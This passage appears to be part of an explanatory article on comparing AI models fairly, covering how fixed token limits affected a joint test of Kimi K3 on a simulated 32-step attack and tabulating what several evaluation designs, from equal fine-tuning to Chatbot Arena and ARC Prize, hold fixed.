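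Giving every model the same token limit works against those that write a lot. Suppose one model uses 3 million tokens per step of a 32-step attack and another uses 6 million. With a limit of 100 million, the first can finish, but the second will run out after 16 steps even if it makes no mistakes. The joint test of Kimi K3 used this limit on a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi got to step 17 on average, and the strongest US models to step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one run out of ten. Its average may understate what it could do with more tokens, though the assessment doesn't report how many runs ended at the limit.

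thezvi's *On Kimi K3* notes that Kimi's published scores all come from maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol use in similar tests. These scores fairly measure what Kimi can do when token use doesn't matter, but they are a poor basis for saying that it matches a rival that used fewer tokens. Testing each model at several token budgets would show whether the ranking changes. AISI did a little of this in its earlier hacking tests, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when the token limit was much higher.

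### What each evaluation holds fixed

The designs control for different causes of a score difference, and none controls for all five in the table below. A study would come closest if it fine-tuned every model equally, then tested them on private questions in one harness and at several budgets. This would require access to the closed models' weights or a much better fine-tuning service than providers now offer.

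| Evaluation | Task training | Harness | Test-time budget | Novelty of questions | Evaluator effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed: same data for every model | Fixed | Little room to vary, as most answers are short | Free: models may have seen the public questions | Fixed: same search over training settings |
| Equal reinforcement learning (Wang and Heckel) | Fixed: same procedure, but responses differ by family | Fixed after training, not before | Fixed after training: 3,072 tokens per answer | Free: public questions, also used for training | Fixed, though the recipe may suit one family |
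| Tests with held-out questions (CAISI) | Free | Fixed: same agent software | Fixed token limits for agent tasks | Controlled on two of nine tests | Mostly fixed: no extra training, but some settings follow the developer's advice |
| Votes on users' prompts (Chatbot Arena) | Free, with unequal access to practice data | Mostly fixed: same website | Largely free; the site caps the length of prompts | Partly controlled: new prompts, some of them repeats | Free: some developers test many versions |
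| Common harness (ARC Prize, Standard) | Free | Fixed | Effort and cost reported, not equalised | Controlled: semi-private games | Fixed |
| Provider's harness (ARC Prize, Provider Adapter) | Free | Free: uses the provider's memory features | Effort and cost reported, not equalised | Controlled: semi-private games | Free: depends on work with each provider |
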